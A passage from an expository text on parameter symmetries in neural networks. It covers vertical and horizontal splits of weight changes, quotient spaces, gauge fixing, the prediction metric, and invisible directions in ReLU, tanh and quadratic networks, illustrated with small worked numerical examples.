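| (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) | 80% |
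| (4, 0.5) | (0.985, −0.123) | (0.015, 0.123) | 98% |
| (√2, √2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% |

In a network with millions of weights, inverting TᵀT could be expensive, but for rescaling it is trivial. The generator of each unit touches only that unit's weights, so TᵀT is diagonal and the units separate:

ξᵢ = (wᵢ·uᵢ − p aᵢsᵢ) / (‖wᵢ‖² + p²aᵢ²)

For the ReLU unit with a = 5 and w = (3, 4), raising the outgoing weight a by 1 gives ξ = −5/50 = −0.1. The vertical and horizontal parts each raise a by 0.5, but the vertical part changes w by (−0.3, −0.4) and the horizontal part changes it by (0.3, 0.4).

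For a matrix product, TᵀT has r² rows and columns, or 4,096 of each for an attention head of size 64. It is cheaper to look for M directly. Subtracting (−BM, MA) from (E, F) has to leave a horizontal change, and putting the difference into the condition for H gives

(BᵀB)M + M(AAᵀ) = FAᵀ − BᵀE

This is a Sylvester equation, in which the unknown matrix M is multiplied on the left in one term and on the right in another. If we diagonalize BᵀB and AAᵀ, which are only r × r, we can find each entry of M in the new bases by dividing by the sum of two eigenvalues, one from each matrix. The solution is unique when all these sums are positive, which holds if A or B has rank r.

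Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks*, derives an equation of the same type for a network that squares its hidden values and adds them up, f(x) = ‖Uᵀx‖². The function depends on U only through UUᵀ, so multiplying U on the right by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) leaves it unchanged. The generators of rotations are the skew-symmetric matrices Ω, those with Ωᵀ = −Ω. The vertical vectors are UΩ, and a change Δ is horizontal when UᵀΔ is symmetric. To split a change Z, one solves

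SΩ + ΩS = UᵀZ − ZᵀU, with S = UᵀU

and subtracts UΩ from Z. Take the 2 × 2 matrix U with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, and let Z raise only the upper right entry, by 1. The upper right entry of the equation reads (4 + 1)Ω₁₂ = 2, so Ω₁₂ = 0.4. The vertical part then changes the two off-diagonal entries by 0.8 and −0.4, and the horizontal part changes them by 0.2 and 0.4. These are the numbers from the two-weight network at (2, 1), although the symmetry here is a rotation.

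### The freedom in choosing H

The symmetry fixes V completely. H also depends on what counts as a right angle, and that depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two weight changes to get a number. The ordinary dot product treats a change of 0.1 in a as exactly as large as a change of 0.1 in b. Nothing in the function f(x) = abx requires this. If N is the matrix of some other inner product uᵀNv, the projection becomes

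v_V = T(TᵀNT)⁻¹TᵀNv

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *On the analysis of optimization with fixed-rank matrices*, study gradient descent with an inner product that scales changes in each factor of a matrix product by the size of the other factor. In the two-weight network, this inner product multiplies the term for a by b² and the term for b by a². H then consists of the multiples of (a, b), which change both weights by the same percentage.

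Any subspace H that shares only the zero vector with V, and together with V spans the whole weight space, splits every change in exactly one way, so no inner product is needed. *Quotient-Space Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same point about the horizontal space, and *On Geometric Connections of Embedded and Quotient Geometries in Riemannian Fixed-rank Matrix Optimization* (2021) deliberately picks an H that is not at right angles to V in the inner product it uses elsewhere. At (2, 1), four possible choices of H split the change (1, 0) as follows.

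| Choice of H | H contains the multiples of | Vertical part | Horizontal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary right angles | (1, 2) | (0.8, −0.4) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Right angles after weighting by b² and a² | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Changes in a only | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Changes in b only | (0, 1) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

How much of a weight change is vertical therefore depends on the choice of H. For (1, 0), the vertical part ranges from zero to a vector longer than the change itself. But any two horizontal parts in the table differ by a multiple of (−2, 1), and all four raise the slope ab at the same rate, 1. Dong and Cheng therefore treat the ordinary right angle as "a gauge choice", a convenient way of picking one representative. The right angle is also the natural default for studying plain gradient descent, which uses the ordinary dot product to define the gradient.

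### The quotient space

The four horizontal parts all represent the same velocity in the quotient space, where each orbit counts as a single point. For the two-weight network with a and b both positive, every orbit is a hyperbola ab = s, so the quotient is the half-line of positive slopes s. A tangent vector of the quotient is a weight change with its vertical part ignored, so two changes at θ represent the same tangent vector if their difference lies in V. Choosing H picks one representative of each tangent vector, called its horizontal lift. Cheng notes that the shortest lift is the one at ordinary right angles to the orbit. At (2, 1), for a slope rising at rate 1, this lift is (0.2, 0.4), with length 0.447. The other three candidates have lengths 0.559, 1 and 0.5.

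This method comes from optimization over matrices. Absil, Mahony and Sepulchre (2008), in *Optimization Algorithms on Matrix Manifolds*, set out the framework used in later work on fixed-rank matrices, and Boumal (2023), in *Quotient manifolds*, gives a textbook account of how to compute on a quotient through lifts. Lifts are useful in practice because a computer cannot store an orbit but can store one point on it and one horizontal vector at that point. Mishra, Meyer and colleagues (2012), in *Fixed-rank matrix factorizations and Riemannian low-rank optimization*, apply the framework to matrix products, which have the same symmetry as a LoRA adapter. The weight space of a rank-8 adapter on a 768 × 768 matrix has 12,288 dimensions, of which 64 are vertical, so the quotient has 12,224 dimensions.

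Calculus on the quotient requires it to be a smooth manifold, a space that looks like flat space near every point. A standard theorem guarantees this when the group acts freely and properly. An action is free if no element except the identity leaves any point fixed. It is proper if, whenever a sequence of points θₙ and the moved points gₙ·θₙ both converge, some subsequence of the group elements gₙ converges too.

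A free action may not be proper. If we remove only the origin from the weight plane of the two-weight network, rescaling by c > 0 acts freely on the rest. But c = 1/ε takes (1, ε) to (ε, 1). As ε shrinks, the first point approaches (1, 0) and the second approaches (0, 1), while c grows without limit. The orbits of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are different points of the quotient, yet every neighborhood of one overlaps every neighborhood of the other, which cannot happen in a manifold. Requiring b ≠ 0 removes the problem. For matrix products, Mishra and colleagues require both factors to have full rank. Cheng also assumes full rank, which makes the action free. The action is automatically proper because the orthogonal matrices form a compact group, so gₙ cannot grow without limit.

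Dong and Cheng assume less than the standard theorem does. They require a proper action that is locally free, meaning that no continuous family of group elements fixes a point, though isolated elements may. The quotient is then in general only an orbifold, which can have sharp points like the tip of a cone. Their conclusion still holds because they consider only regular points, where the vertical directions are the only invisible ones. If some reordering and rescaling of the units left the weights fixed, two units would have proportional incoming weights. One could then raise one outgoing weight and lower the other without changing the function. This direction would be invisible but not vertical, so the point would not be regular.

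Measuring lengths on the quotient also requires the symmetries to preserve the inner product. Rotations preserve ordinary lengths, so in Cheng's network the shortest lift of a given tangent vector has the same length at every point of the orbit. The map from weights to functions is then a Riemannian submersion, which means it preserves the lengths of horizontal vectors. *The Geometry of the Deep Linear Network* (Menon, 2024) uses the same kind of map for products of many square matrices. It first restricts the weights to a set where W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} = W_kW_kᵀ for each pair of neighboring layers and the remaining symmetries are orthogonal.

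Rescaling does not preserve ordinary lengths or right angles. The shortest lift of "slope rises at rate 1" has length 0.447 at (2, 1) but 0.248 at (4, 0.5), so the dot product assigns no single length to this velocity on the quotient. Rescaling (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) also turns the horizontal direction (1, 2) into the direction (2, 1), which is not horizontal at the new point because H there consists of the multiples of (0.5, 4). Under the inner product of Dong and colleagues, rescaling preserves both lengths and right angles, and the lift has a squared length of 0.5 at every point of the orbit.

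This exposes a small mismatch in Dong and Cheng's paper, which defines H as the directions at ordinary right angles to the orbit but proves a theorem about horizontal spaces that the symmetries carry into one another. The mismatch is harmless because Dong and Cheng measure a weight change by how much it alters the outputs. The vertical part doesn't contribute to this measure, so any choice of H gives the same length.

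### Gauge fixing

Instead of working with whole orbits, one can pick a single point on each. This is gauge fixing, a term from physics, where a gauge is a choice among equivalent descriptions. For hidden units with nonzero incoming weights, Dong and Cheng impose ‖wᵢ‖ = 1 and move the scale into the outgoing weight:

(aᵢ, wᵢ) → (‖wᵢ‖^p aᵢ, wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖)

The ReLU unit with a = 5 and w = (3, 4) becomes one with a = 25 and w = (0.6, 0.8). In the two-weight network, (4, 0.5) and (√2, √2) both become (2, 1). Normalizing the units removes all rescaling freedom but does not fix their order, so permutations still connect separate points.

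The points that satisfy the rule form a surface that crosses the orbits, and the directions within that surface are another valid choice of H. In the two-weight network with b positive, the rule is b = 1 and the surface is a horizontal line, so this H contains only changes in a. With this H, the change (1, 0) at (2, 1) has no vertical part, as in the third row of the table above.

Matrix products also have classical gauges. Requiring the columns of B to be orthonormal leaves only the orthogonal matrices as symmetries, which for r = 8 reduces the redundancy from 64 dimensions to 28. If the factors are in general position, also requiring A to be triangular removes all the remaining symmetries except sign flips. Mishra and colleagues describe constraints of this kind but keep the redundant weights and compute with horizontal vectors instead.

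## Why predictions respond only to the transverse part

The four ways of splitting the change (1, 0) at (2, 1) gave four different horizontal parts, and all of them raised the slope ab at the same rate. Dong and Cheng prove the general fact behind this. Let θ be a regular point and u any weight change, with vertical part u_V and horizontal part u_H. Then

Ju = Ju_H and Ju_V = 0

To first order, the predictions change exactly as they would if the vertical part were absent.

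### The proof

A functional symmetry, in the sense of Zhao and colleagues, preserves the output for every input. The predictions therefore stay the same along any smooth path g(t) through the group that starts at the identity:

Φ(g(t)·θ) = Φ(θ)

The right side does not depend on t, so the derivative of the left side is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at t = 0 is J times the velocity of the weights, which is a vertical vector. Every vertical vector is the velocity of some such path, so J sends all of V to zero. The rest is linearity:

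Ju = J(u_V + u_H) = Ju_V + Ju_H = Ju_H

If the weights follow a smooth path θ(t), the same argument applies to the velocity θ̇ at each moment:

dΦ/dt = Jθ̇ = Jθ̇_H

At (2, 1), the two-weight network has Jacobian J = (1, 2) for the input 1. Changing the weights in the direction (1, 0) raises the slope at rate 1. All of this increase comes from the horizontal part of the change, (0.2, 0.4), which contributes 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. The vertical part, (0.8, −0.4), contributes 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.

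The ReLU unit with a = 5 and w = (3, 4) works the same way. For any input x with w·x > 0, the unit contributes a(w·x) to the output, and raising a at rate 1 raises this contribution at rate w·x. The vertical part of this motion raises a at rate 0.5 and shrinks w at relative rate 0.1, so the contribution changes at rate 0.5(w·x) − 5 × 0.1(w·x) = 0. The horizontal part raises a at rate 0.5 and grows w at relative rate 0.1, so the contribution changes at the full rate, 0.5(w·x) + 5 × 0.1(w·x) = w·x.

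The vertical part of the velocity doesn't affect predictions, even when it is much larger than the horizontal part. At (2, 1), weights moving with velocity (1, 2) raise the slope at rate 5. Adding ten times the orbit direction (−2, 1) gives the velocity (−19, 12), which is about ten times as fast, but the slope still rises at rate 5.

### What the proof needs

Dong and Cheng state the result for regular points, where V is the whole kernel of J. Their proof uses only that V lies inside the kernel, so the result also holds at points with other invisible directions, as long as J exists there.

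At a regular point, every nonzero horizontal change alters the predictions at a nonzero rate. If such a change had no first-order effect, it would lie in the kernel and therefore, by regularity, in V, but H and V share only the zero vector. At a point that is not regular, a nonzero horizontal change can have no first-order effect. For example, if the only recorded input is 0, the two-weight network has J = (0, 0) at (2, 1), so neither the horizontal direction (1, 2) nor the vertical one changes the predictions to first order.

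Any two choices of H give horizontal parts of the same change that differ by a vertical vector. J sends vertical vectors to zero, so its output is the same for every choice of H, which is why the four splits agreed.

In ReLU networks, J may not exist where the input to a hidden unit is exactly zero for one of the recorded examples, because the output has a kink there. Moving along the orbit still leaves the predictions unchanged at such a point, but the step that uses linearity no longer works. Positive rescaling never changes the sign of a unit's input, so if the output has no kink at one point on an orbit, it has none anywhere on that orbit.

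The result holds trivially for a network whose only symmetries are discrete, such as a tanh network, because every weight change is transverse.

### Straight steps and curved orbits

Moving along the orbit itself changes nothing at all, however far the weights go. A weight update, however, is a straight step, which leaves the orbit wherever the orbit curves. A step of size ε along (−2, 1) from (2, 1) gives the slope

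(2 − 2ε)(1 + ε) = 2 − 2ε²

There is no term proportional to ε, as the proposition guarantees. The ε² term is why ε = 0.1 gave 1.98 instead of 2 in the earlier example. More generally, a step of ε(−a, b) from any point (a, b) multiplies the slope by 1 − ε².

For large steps the missing first-order term is no protection. With ε = 1, the step from (2, 1) ends at (0, 2), where the network outputs zero for every input. Breaking the same journey into N equal values of ε and recomputing the orbit direction after each step brings the weights back towards the orbit:

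| Number of steps N | ε for each step | Final slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.998 |

Each of the N steps causes an error of order 1/N², so the total error shrinks like 1/N. In the limit the weights follow the hyperbola and the slope stays at 2.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) show in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* how much damage finite steps in invisible directions can do in trained networks. They study the Laplace approximation, which represents uncertainty about the trained weights by a Gaussian centered on them. The training data narrow this Gaussian only in directions that change the predictions, so it is widest in the invisible ones. Roy and colleagues trained a network with 44,000 weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, then drew new weights from the Gaussian and averaged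 the resulting predictions. Accuracy on test images was 14.6%, compared with about 10% for guessing.

They then kept the Gaussian but replaced the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights. Accuracy rose to 92.6%. This cruder model does better because moving any distance along an invisible direction leaves its predictions on the training data unchanged. In the two-weight network, the expansion around (2, 1) replaces the slope ab with a + 2b − 2. The weights with slope 2 then form the straight line a + 2b = 4 instead of a hyperbola. The point (0, 2) lies on that line, so the expanded model still predicts 2x there, while the real network predicts zero.

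A third method used the real network but took many short random steps in visible directions, recomputing those directions as it went. It reached 98.7%.

The comparison does not isolate parameter symmetries, because some invisible directions in these networks come from no known symmetry. Samples from the Gaussian also move a finite distance in visible directions, where a first-order expansion has its own errors. Still, Roy and colleagues have further evidence for their explanation. Sampling from the Gaussian did less harm when they gave a network of fixed size more training data, which leaves fewer invisible directions.

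### Loss gradients are at right angles to the orbit

Suppose the loss depends on the weights only through the predictions, so that L(θ) = ℓ(Φ(θ)) for some function ℓ. Let r be the gradient of ℓ with respect to the predictions. For squared error, r is the list of errors. The chain rule gives

∇L = Jᵀr

The dot product of this gradient with a vertical vector v is

v·(Jᵀr) = (Jv)·r = 0

The gradient is therefore horizontal when H consists of the directions perpendicular to the orbit under the usual dot product. In the example with input 1 and target 3, the gradient at (2, 1) is (−1, −2), and its dot product with the orbit's tangent (−2, 1) is 2 − 2 = 0.

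In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive the same orthogonality assuming only that the transformation preserves the loss, which is a weaker condition than preserving the predictions. Suppose a network has two outputs, a₁x and a₂x, and both targets are zero. Rotating the vector (a₁, a₂) preserves the squared error but changes the predictions. The loss gradient is orthogonal to the direction of rotation, but J does not map that direction to zero. So showing that the gradient is orthogonal to a direction does not prove that moving along it leaves the predictions unchanged.

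For particular layers, orthogonality gives equations that the gradient must satisfy at every training step, whatever the data. In the table, G with a subscript is the gradient with respect to the weight, vector or matrix in the subscript. The first three conditions are among those that Kunin and colleagues list, without biases, and the last is the horizontal condition for matrix products from the previous section.

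| Component | Condition on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Softmax of Wx | Each column of G_W sums to zero |
| Unit with weights w before batch normalization | w·G_w = 0 |
| ReLU unit with weights w and a | w·G_w = aG_a |
| Matrix product BA | BᵀG_B = G_A Aᵀ |

Practical training usually estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. The loss on a minibatch also depends only on predictions, so its gradient is at right angles to the orbit too. Suppose the two-weight network has a second training example with input 2 and target 1. At (2, 1) it predicts 4 for that input, and the gradient for this example is (6, 12). The gradient for the first example is (−1, −2). These gradients point in opposite directions, but both are multiples of (1, 2). Kunin and colleagues conclude that the noise from random sampling has no component along the orbit. In symbols, if Σ is the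 covariance matrix of the minibatch gradients, then Σv = 0 for every vertical v.

The assumption about the loss excludes a penalty on the size of the weights, which can change along an orbit. The conclusion is also about the gradient and may not hold for the step an optimizer takes. Adam, for example, divides each coordinate of the gradient by its own running scale, which can turn a horizontal gradient into a step with a vertical part.

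With these qualifications, the gradient is orthogonal to the orbit, so a plain gradient descent step has no component along it. Removing such a component therefore can't speed up training, although one might expect redundant weights to waste part of every step. Guerrero (2026) proves this for attention in *Directions That Don't Drift* and concludes that it rules out one common reason for using optimizers that respect the geometry of the weights.

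Guerrero also shows that a standard projection can remove the wrong directions in attention when the query and key matrices each have orthonormal columns. Rotating both matrices together preserves the attention scores, but rotating only the query matrix changes them. The projection treats each matrix as if it had its own rotation symmetry, so it removes about 24% of the gradient that the orthonormality constraint allows. Guerrero's own optimizer beats AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, by 6.79 percentage points on an image classification task with 10,000 training images. But in experiments that switched the optimizer's components on and off, the whole gain came from the step-size rule.

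### The metric that predictions induce

The ordinary length of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect, since a long vertical change may do nothing to first order. Dong and Cheng instead measure weight changes by what they do to the n recorded predictions:

⟨u, v⟩_Φ = (1/n)(Ju)·(Jv) = (1/n)uᵀJᵀJv

The squared length of u is then the average squared rate at which the predictions change as the parameters move along u. For the two-weight network at (2, 1) with the single input 1, JᵀJ is the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). The change (1, 0) has length 1, and the vertical direction (−2, 1) has length 0.

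JᵀJ is also called the Gauss–Newton matrix, after the classical method for least-squares fitting. *A Coordinate-Free Construction of Scalable Natural Gradient* (2018) derives it and two related matrices by choosing a way to measure changes in the outputs and carrying it back to the weights. Ordinary distance between outputs gives JᵀJ. For outputs that define a probability distribution, the Fisher metric measures how easily two nearby distributions can be told apart from data. It gives JᵀFJ, where F is the Fisher matrix of the outputs. The generalized Gauss–Newton matrix replaces F with the matrix of second derivatives of a convex function. All three are zero on V, because J acts first and sends every vertical vector to zero.

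The middle matrix can add invisible directions of its own. In a classifier that ends in softmax, raising all the scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. This change shows up in J if the recorded predictions are the scores, but F sends it to zero.

A true metric gives every nonzero vector a positive length, so JᵀJ does not define one on the weight space when V is nonzero. But at a regular point, only the vertical directions have length zero. Each nonzero velocity on the quotient has a nonzero horizontal lift, so it has positive length.

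This length also has to be the same at every point of the orbit. To see that it is, fix a group element g and let A be the matrix that carries a small change at θ to the corresponding change at g·θ. Since Φ(g·θ) = Φ(θ) for every θ, differentiating with respect to θ gives

J(g·θ)A = J(θ)

The transported change Au therefore has the same effect on the predictions at g·θ as u has at θ. Dong and Cheng conclude that the prediction metric defines exactly one metric on the quotient at regular points.

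In the two-weight network, the symmetry that takes (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) doubles a and halves b, so it carries the change (1, 0) to (2, 0) and doubles its ordinary length. At (4, 0.5), J is (0.5, 4), so the slope changes at rate 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same rate as at (2, 1). The prediction metric therefore gives a quotient velocity the same length along the whole orbit, while the ordinary dot product does not. *iMuon* (2026), which develops an optimizer for constrained matrices, requires this kind of invariance for optimization on a quotient to make sense. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) allows any fixed metric on the quotient, while the metric here comes from the predictions and is determined once the inputs are fixed.

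When both weights are positive and the only input is 1, the quotient is the half-line of positive slopes and its metric is ordinary distance, so the functions 2x and 3x are 1 apart. When the inputs are 1 and 3, the outputs of the two functions differ by 1 and 3, and the distance between the functions is the root mean square of these differences, √5 ≈ 2.24.

On the full weight plane, two settings can compute the same function and still be a positive distance apart. Roy and colleagues prove that the distance between two settings is zero exactly when a path joins them along which the predictions on the data never change. The settings (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both compute 2x, but every path between them passes through a slope of zero. For the input 1, the distance between them is 4, because the slope has to fall from 2 to 0 and then rise back to 2.

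### Choosing a step when JᵀJ has no inverse

The Gauss–Newton method requires inverting JᵀJ, which is impossible when the matrix sends some directions to zero. *Gauss-Newton drifting extends natural gradient descent* (2026) replaces the inverse with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which exists even when the inverse does not and gives the shortest of the equally good steps.

The shortest step is always at right angles to the kernel of J, and hence to the orbit. To raise the slope of the two-weight network at rate 1 from (2, 1), the shortest step is the horizontal lift (0.2, 0.4) from the previous section. Adding a small multiple of the identity to JᵀJ, a common way to make it invertible, also gives a horizontal step.

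Dong and Cheng define a gradient on the quotient using the prediction metric instead of the ordinary dot product. In the example with target 3, the horizontal lift of this gradient at (2, 1) is (−0.2, −0.4), while the ordinary gradient is (−1, −2). Both are horizontal, but descending along the first raises the slope at rate 1, and descending along the second raises it at rate 5. In larger networks the two gradients can also point in different directions, so training that moves only horizontally may not follow the steepest path on the quotient.

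### The velocity belongs to one weight setting

The settings (2, 1) and (4, 0.5) are at distance zero in the prediction metric, but J differs between them, so raising a at rate 1 has twice the effect at (2, 1) as at (4, 0.5). This is consistent with invariance, which requires a change to have the same effect as its transported version, not the same effect as an equal numerical change at another point.

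Dong and Cheng describe the evolution of the function as "blind to vertical motion". This is accurate for the velocity at a given moment but not for a whole training run, because vertical motion changes the J that multiplies the next horizontal velocity. Two networks on the same orbit can therefore start with identical predictions and learn from the same example at different speeds. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) makes a related distinction, showing that a network's loss can have a symmetry that its learning dynamics lack.

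## Invisible directions that no listed symmetry explains

At a point that is not regular, J also maps some horizontal weight changes to zero, so removing the vertical part of a change does not remove everything that J maps to zero.

The two-weight network has one such point, the origin. The settings (1, 0) and (0, 0) both compute the zero function. At (1, 0), the Jacobian for the input 1 is (0, 1). Its kernel is the set of multiples of (1, 0), which are also the directions tangent to the orbit, so (1, 0) is a regular point. At (0, 0), the Jacobian is (0, 0), so every direction is invisible. But the orbit of the origin is a single point, so V contains only the zero vector. A step of (ε, ε) from the origin is therefore horizontal, and it raises the slope from 0 to ε², with no first-order term.

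A point has invisible directions that no listed symmetry explains when the number of weights D minus the rank of J exceeds the dimension of the orbit. The result is the same everywhere on an orbit, because J at one point equals J at any other multiplied by an invertible matrix. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that rescaling a ReLU unit preserves the rank of JᵀJ but generally changes its eigenvalues. Settings on different orbits can give different results even when they compute the same function, as (1, 0) and (0, 0) do. The survey by Zhao and colleagues reports that the rank can also vary this way in ReLU networks.

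### Too few examples

J has one row for each recorded output, so its rank cannot exceed the number of rows. The 784-input ReLU network has 785,000 weights and one output, so the 60,000 MNIST training images give J 60,000 rows. At least 725,000 dimensions of weight change therefore leave the training predictions unchanged to first order. Rescaling accounts for 1,000 of them. Reducing the kernel of J to those 1,000 dimensions would require at least 784,000 recorded inputs.

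If the rows of J are linearly independent and the output has no kink at the recorded inputs, the implicit function theorem shows that the weight settings giving the same 60,000 predictions form a smooth surface of 725,000 dimensions near the current one. Every invisible direction is tangent to this surface, so the weights can move along a curve that starts in that direction without changing any of these predictions. A training gradient Jᵀr is a combination of the rows of J, so it is perpendicular to the whole surface, not only to the orbit.

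Most of these directions change the predictions on other images, so any symmetries behind them must be data-dependent. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) construct a large family of such symmetries for a network with one hidden layer and more hidden units than examples. With k examples, they choose k hidden units whose activations on those examples form an invertible k × k matrix. They then change all the weights of the other units in any way and solve a linear system for the chosen units' outgoing weights so that the outputs on the k examples stay the same.

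For example, f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(x/2) has two units, and its output at x = 1 is 1.224. Raising the second unit's incoming weight from 0.5 to 2 raises its contribution at x = 1 from 0.462 to 0.964. Lowering the first unit's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.341 then restores the output at x = 1 to 1.224, but the two changes together lower the output at x = 2 from 1.726 to 1.328.

The group here consists of vectors under addition, since successive changes to the free weights add up. For a tanh network with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and 100 examples, the group has 900 × 785 = 706,500 dimensions, while the kernel of J has 784,900. The other 78,400 dimensions involve the incoming weights of the 100 compensating units, which this construction holds fixed. None of these directions comes from a functional symmetry of the tanh network, because its known functional symmetries are all discrete.

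Zhao and colleagues also prove that smooth output-preserving transformations in a broad class can be broken into steps that each change at most k + 1 hidden units. This suggests searching for symmetries in small parts of a network. Their search trains a neural network to represent the transformation, using a loss that penalizes transformations that change the outputs, fail to compose like a group action or barely move the weights.

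The method was also tested on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, using a fixed passage of 16 tokens. The learned transformation changes the incoming weights of one feed-forward unit and adjusts the outgoing weights of others to compensate. The output drifted about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Removing the compensation made the drift 49 times larger, even though the weights then moved less. The selected weights moved by a median of only 0.069%, so the experiment demonstrates an approximate symmetry close to the trained weights. In a small sigmoid network, the learned transformation moved the selected weights by a median of 12%, and the same changes had much larger effects on fresh inputs.

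Adding data-dependent symmetries to the group would enlarge V, but the orbits would then depend on the dataset, and moving along them would change the function the network computes.

### A group that is too small

More data does not help if the chosen group omits a functional symmetry. Dong and Cheng illustrate their theory with a network that squares its hidden values, f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)², and list permutations and rescalings as its symmetries. The function depends on the weights only through the symmetric matrix

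Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ

With two inputs and two hidden units there are six weights, but Q has only three free entries. The rank of J is therefore at most 3 and its kernel has at least three dimensions, however many inputs we record. Rescaling supplies two. A direction that mixes the units supplies another:

δw₁ = a₂w₂, δw₂ = −a₁w₁, δa₁ = δa₂ = 0

The product rule gives the resulting change in Q:

δQ = a₁a₂(w₂w₁ᵀ + w₁w₂ᵀ) − a₁a₂(w₁w₂ᵀ + w₂w₁ᵀ) = 0

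When a₁ = a₂ = 1, w₁ = (2, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), the network computes f(x) = 4x₁² + x₂². The mixing direction changes w₁ by (0, 1) and w₂ by (−2, 0). It is perpendicular to both rescaling directions, so it is horizontal for the group of permutations and rescalings, but it is still invisible. A step of 0.1 along it multiplies the function by 1.01, and a step of 0.01 by 1.0001.

This problem is not confined to special weights. With two or more inputs and two or more units, no weight setting at all is regular for permutations and rescalings alone:

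- Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both nonzero. Any rescaling of these units changes a₁ or a₂, but the mixing direction changes neither. It can therefore be vertical only if it is zero, which requires w₁ = w₂ = 0. In that case every change to w₁ is invisible and no nonzero change to w₁ is vertical.
- Suppose one outgoing weight is zero, say a₁. Every change to w₁ is then invisible, while rescaling can only stretch or shrink w₁.

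If we take Dong and Cheng's list of symmetries literally, their proposition about regular points therefore applies to no setting of their own illustrative model. The dimensions also don't match, since dividing out the rescalings in the small example leaves 6 − 2 = 4 dimensions, but the space of symmetric matrices they identify with the quotient has three.

Enlarging the group repairs the account. When a₁ = a₂ = 1, the missing symmetry is a rotation:

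w₁ → w₁ cos t + w₂ sin t, w₂ → w₂ cos t − w₁ sin t

The transformation rotates the pair (w₁·x, w₂·x), which preserves the sum of the squares. If a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, the function is a difference of squares, and the transformation uses hyperbolic functions in place of sine and cosine. Rescaling reduces other nonzero values of aᵢ to these cases.

For h units and d inputs with h ≤ d, the enlarged group has h rescaling dimensions and h(h − 1)/2 mixing dimensions. This leaves hd − h(h − 1)/2 dimensions for the function, or 3 when h = d = 2. *Algebraic Expressivity Certificates for Shallow Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) derives the same number for quadratic networks without outgoing weights, and finds that orthogonal transformations account for all the lost dimensions at typical weights. In Dong and Cheng's model, if the recorded inputs determine Q, every setting with nonzero aᵢ and linearly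 independent wᵢ is regular for the enlarged group.

Dong and Cheng's experiments mostly avoid the problem because they compute curvature and complexity from Q. Using Q as the coordinate treats all weight settings with the same Q as one point, which amounts to dividing by the larger group.

### Dead, duplicate and cancelling units

Even a complete list of symmetries can fail to explain the kernel at special weights. For a tanh network with one hidden layer, Sussmann's theorem leaves only permutations and sign flips, but it excludes some settings. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, describes what happens there. The network has one input and computes

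f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

A setting is reducible if a network with fewer hidden units could compute the same function. This happens in four cases, each with its own free directions:

- If aᵢ = 0, the unit is dead, and bᵢ and cᵢ can take any values.
- If bᵢ = 0, the unit outputs a constant. Its other weights can vary if the output bias d compensates.
- If two units have the same b and c, outgoing weight can move from one to the other as long as the sum stays fixed.
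- If two units have exactly opposite b and c, the difference of their outgoing weights has to stay fixed instead. When that difference is zero, the units cancel and their shared incoming weight and bias are free too.

These freedoms can join settings that are otherwise isolated. Suppose one unit is blank, meaning that all its weights are zero. Copying the incoming weight and bias of unit 1 into the blank unit doesn't change the function, because the blank unit's outgoing weight is zero. The outgoing weight of unit 1 can then move gradually to the copy, after which unit 1 can serve as the blank unit. With the blank unit as temporary storage, a path of nine straight segments can exchange two other units without changing the function at any point. Farrugia-Roberts proves that the settings equivalent to a reducible one always form a connected set. If half the hidden units or fewer would suffice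 for the function, seven segments are enough to join any two equivalent settings.

A duplicate pair also has invisible directions that do not lead to equivalent settings. For example, let f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(x), with both incoming weights equal to 1. Raising one incoming weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no first-order effect, because the two units have the same derivative. But any such step changes the function. At x = 1, a step of 0.1 lowers the output from 1.5232 to 1.5168, and a step of 0.01 has about a hundredth of that effect. The kernel of J can therefore be larger than the space of directions along which the function stays constant. Enlarging the symmetry group could not explain this direction, because no path of equivalent settings leaves the point along it.

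A tanh network with randomly drawn weights is reducible with probability zero. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible networks could still matter because training does not choose weights at random and may favor solutions that need fewer units. This argument is not evidence that training produces reducible networks.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

In ReLU networks with several hidden layers, the exceptional settings can fill whole regions of weight space. ReLU is constant for all negative inputs, so a unit that is off for every input can stay off when the weights change slightly. Tanh is analytic, so in tanh networks the rank of J falls below its maximum only where certain analytic functions vanish, which is a set of zero volume.

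Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, describe four ways in which extra freedom arises:

- A unit never switches on. For example, a second-layer unit with negative incoming weights and a negative bias receives only values of zero or more from the first layer, so it always outputs zero.
- Two units in neighboring layers are never on at the same time. The weight between them then has no effect, because either the first unit sends zero or the second one outputs zero anyway.
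- A later unit is off wherever some detail computed by earlier layers would matter, so the weights behind that detail are free.
- All the values that reach a unit while it is on lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Changing the unit's weights in a way that matters only outside that subspace has no effect.

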